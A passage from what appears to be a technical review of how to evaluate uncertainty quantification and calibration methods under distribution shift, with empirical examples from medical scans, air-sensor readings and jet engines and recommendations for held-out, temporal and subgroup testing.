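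The twelfth method, weighted conformalised quantile regression, gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input and abstains when too few do. It abstained on 85% of inputs under new conditions. Abstaining is sensible when the calibration data contain nothing relevant, but the ranges the method does give can still miss the true value. On the concrete data it answered 3% of the inputs, and its ranges contained the true value for only 67% of those.

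Tuning on the original data also stopped helping under new conditions. Settings that improved validation scores tended to improve scores under the same conditions (rank correlation 0.33) and overlapping conditions (0.40), but under new conditions the correlation was 0.04.

### What to add to the standard test sets

The most valuable addition is a labelled sample from the conditions where the model will be used, such as a particular place, device or season. Band and colleagues set aside 733 Indian scans as a second validation set. A sample of that size would estimate an accuracy of 70% to within about 3 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rank similar methods but easily good enough to reveal overconfidence of 0.17. If the evaluator uses some of the sample to fit a correction, the final test needs different examples.

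If no such sample exists yet, the evaluator can hold out the most recent part of the existing data instead of a random part. Lawal and colleagues trained models on air-sensor readings from before December and tested them on readings from the following winter. For a Gaussian process, at least 93% of true values fell inside the predicted ranges on held-out readings from the earlier months. Only 69 to 74% did from December to March, and the earlier results had shown no sign of this drop.

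Calibration data should come from different patients, machines or sites than the training data. When Lawal and colleagues used readings from the same jet engines for both, the ranges from one conformal method contained 90% of true values on new engines, compared with 96% when the engines were kept separate. In the worst subgroup, the figure fell from 90% to 78%. The model's predictions were more accurate for engines it had been trained on, so the calibration errors were misleadingly small.

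A report should include subgroup scores alongside the average. Under overlapping conditions, the deep ensemble's predicted ranges contained 91% of true values overall but only 81% in the worst subgroup. On several datasets, that subgroup was furthest from the training conditions, where users most need to be warned that a prediction is uncertain.

For each remedy, the evaluator should report the usual scores on clean, mildly shifted and severely shifted data, alongside the same scores for the uncorrected model and for one with an ordinary temperature fitted on clean data. Any unrelated images used for calibration have to stay out of the far-domain test set, because the model's confidence has already been adjusted to them. The evaluator should also test prediction-time batch normalisation with small batches and with batches dominated by a single class.
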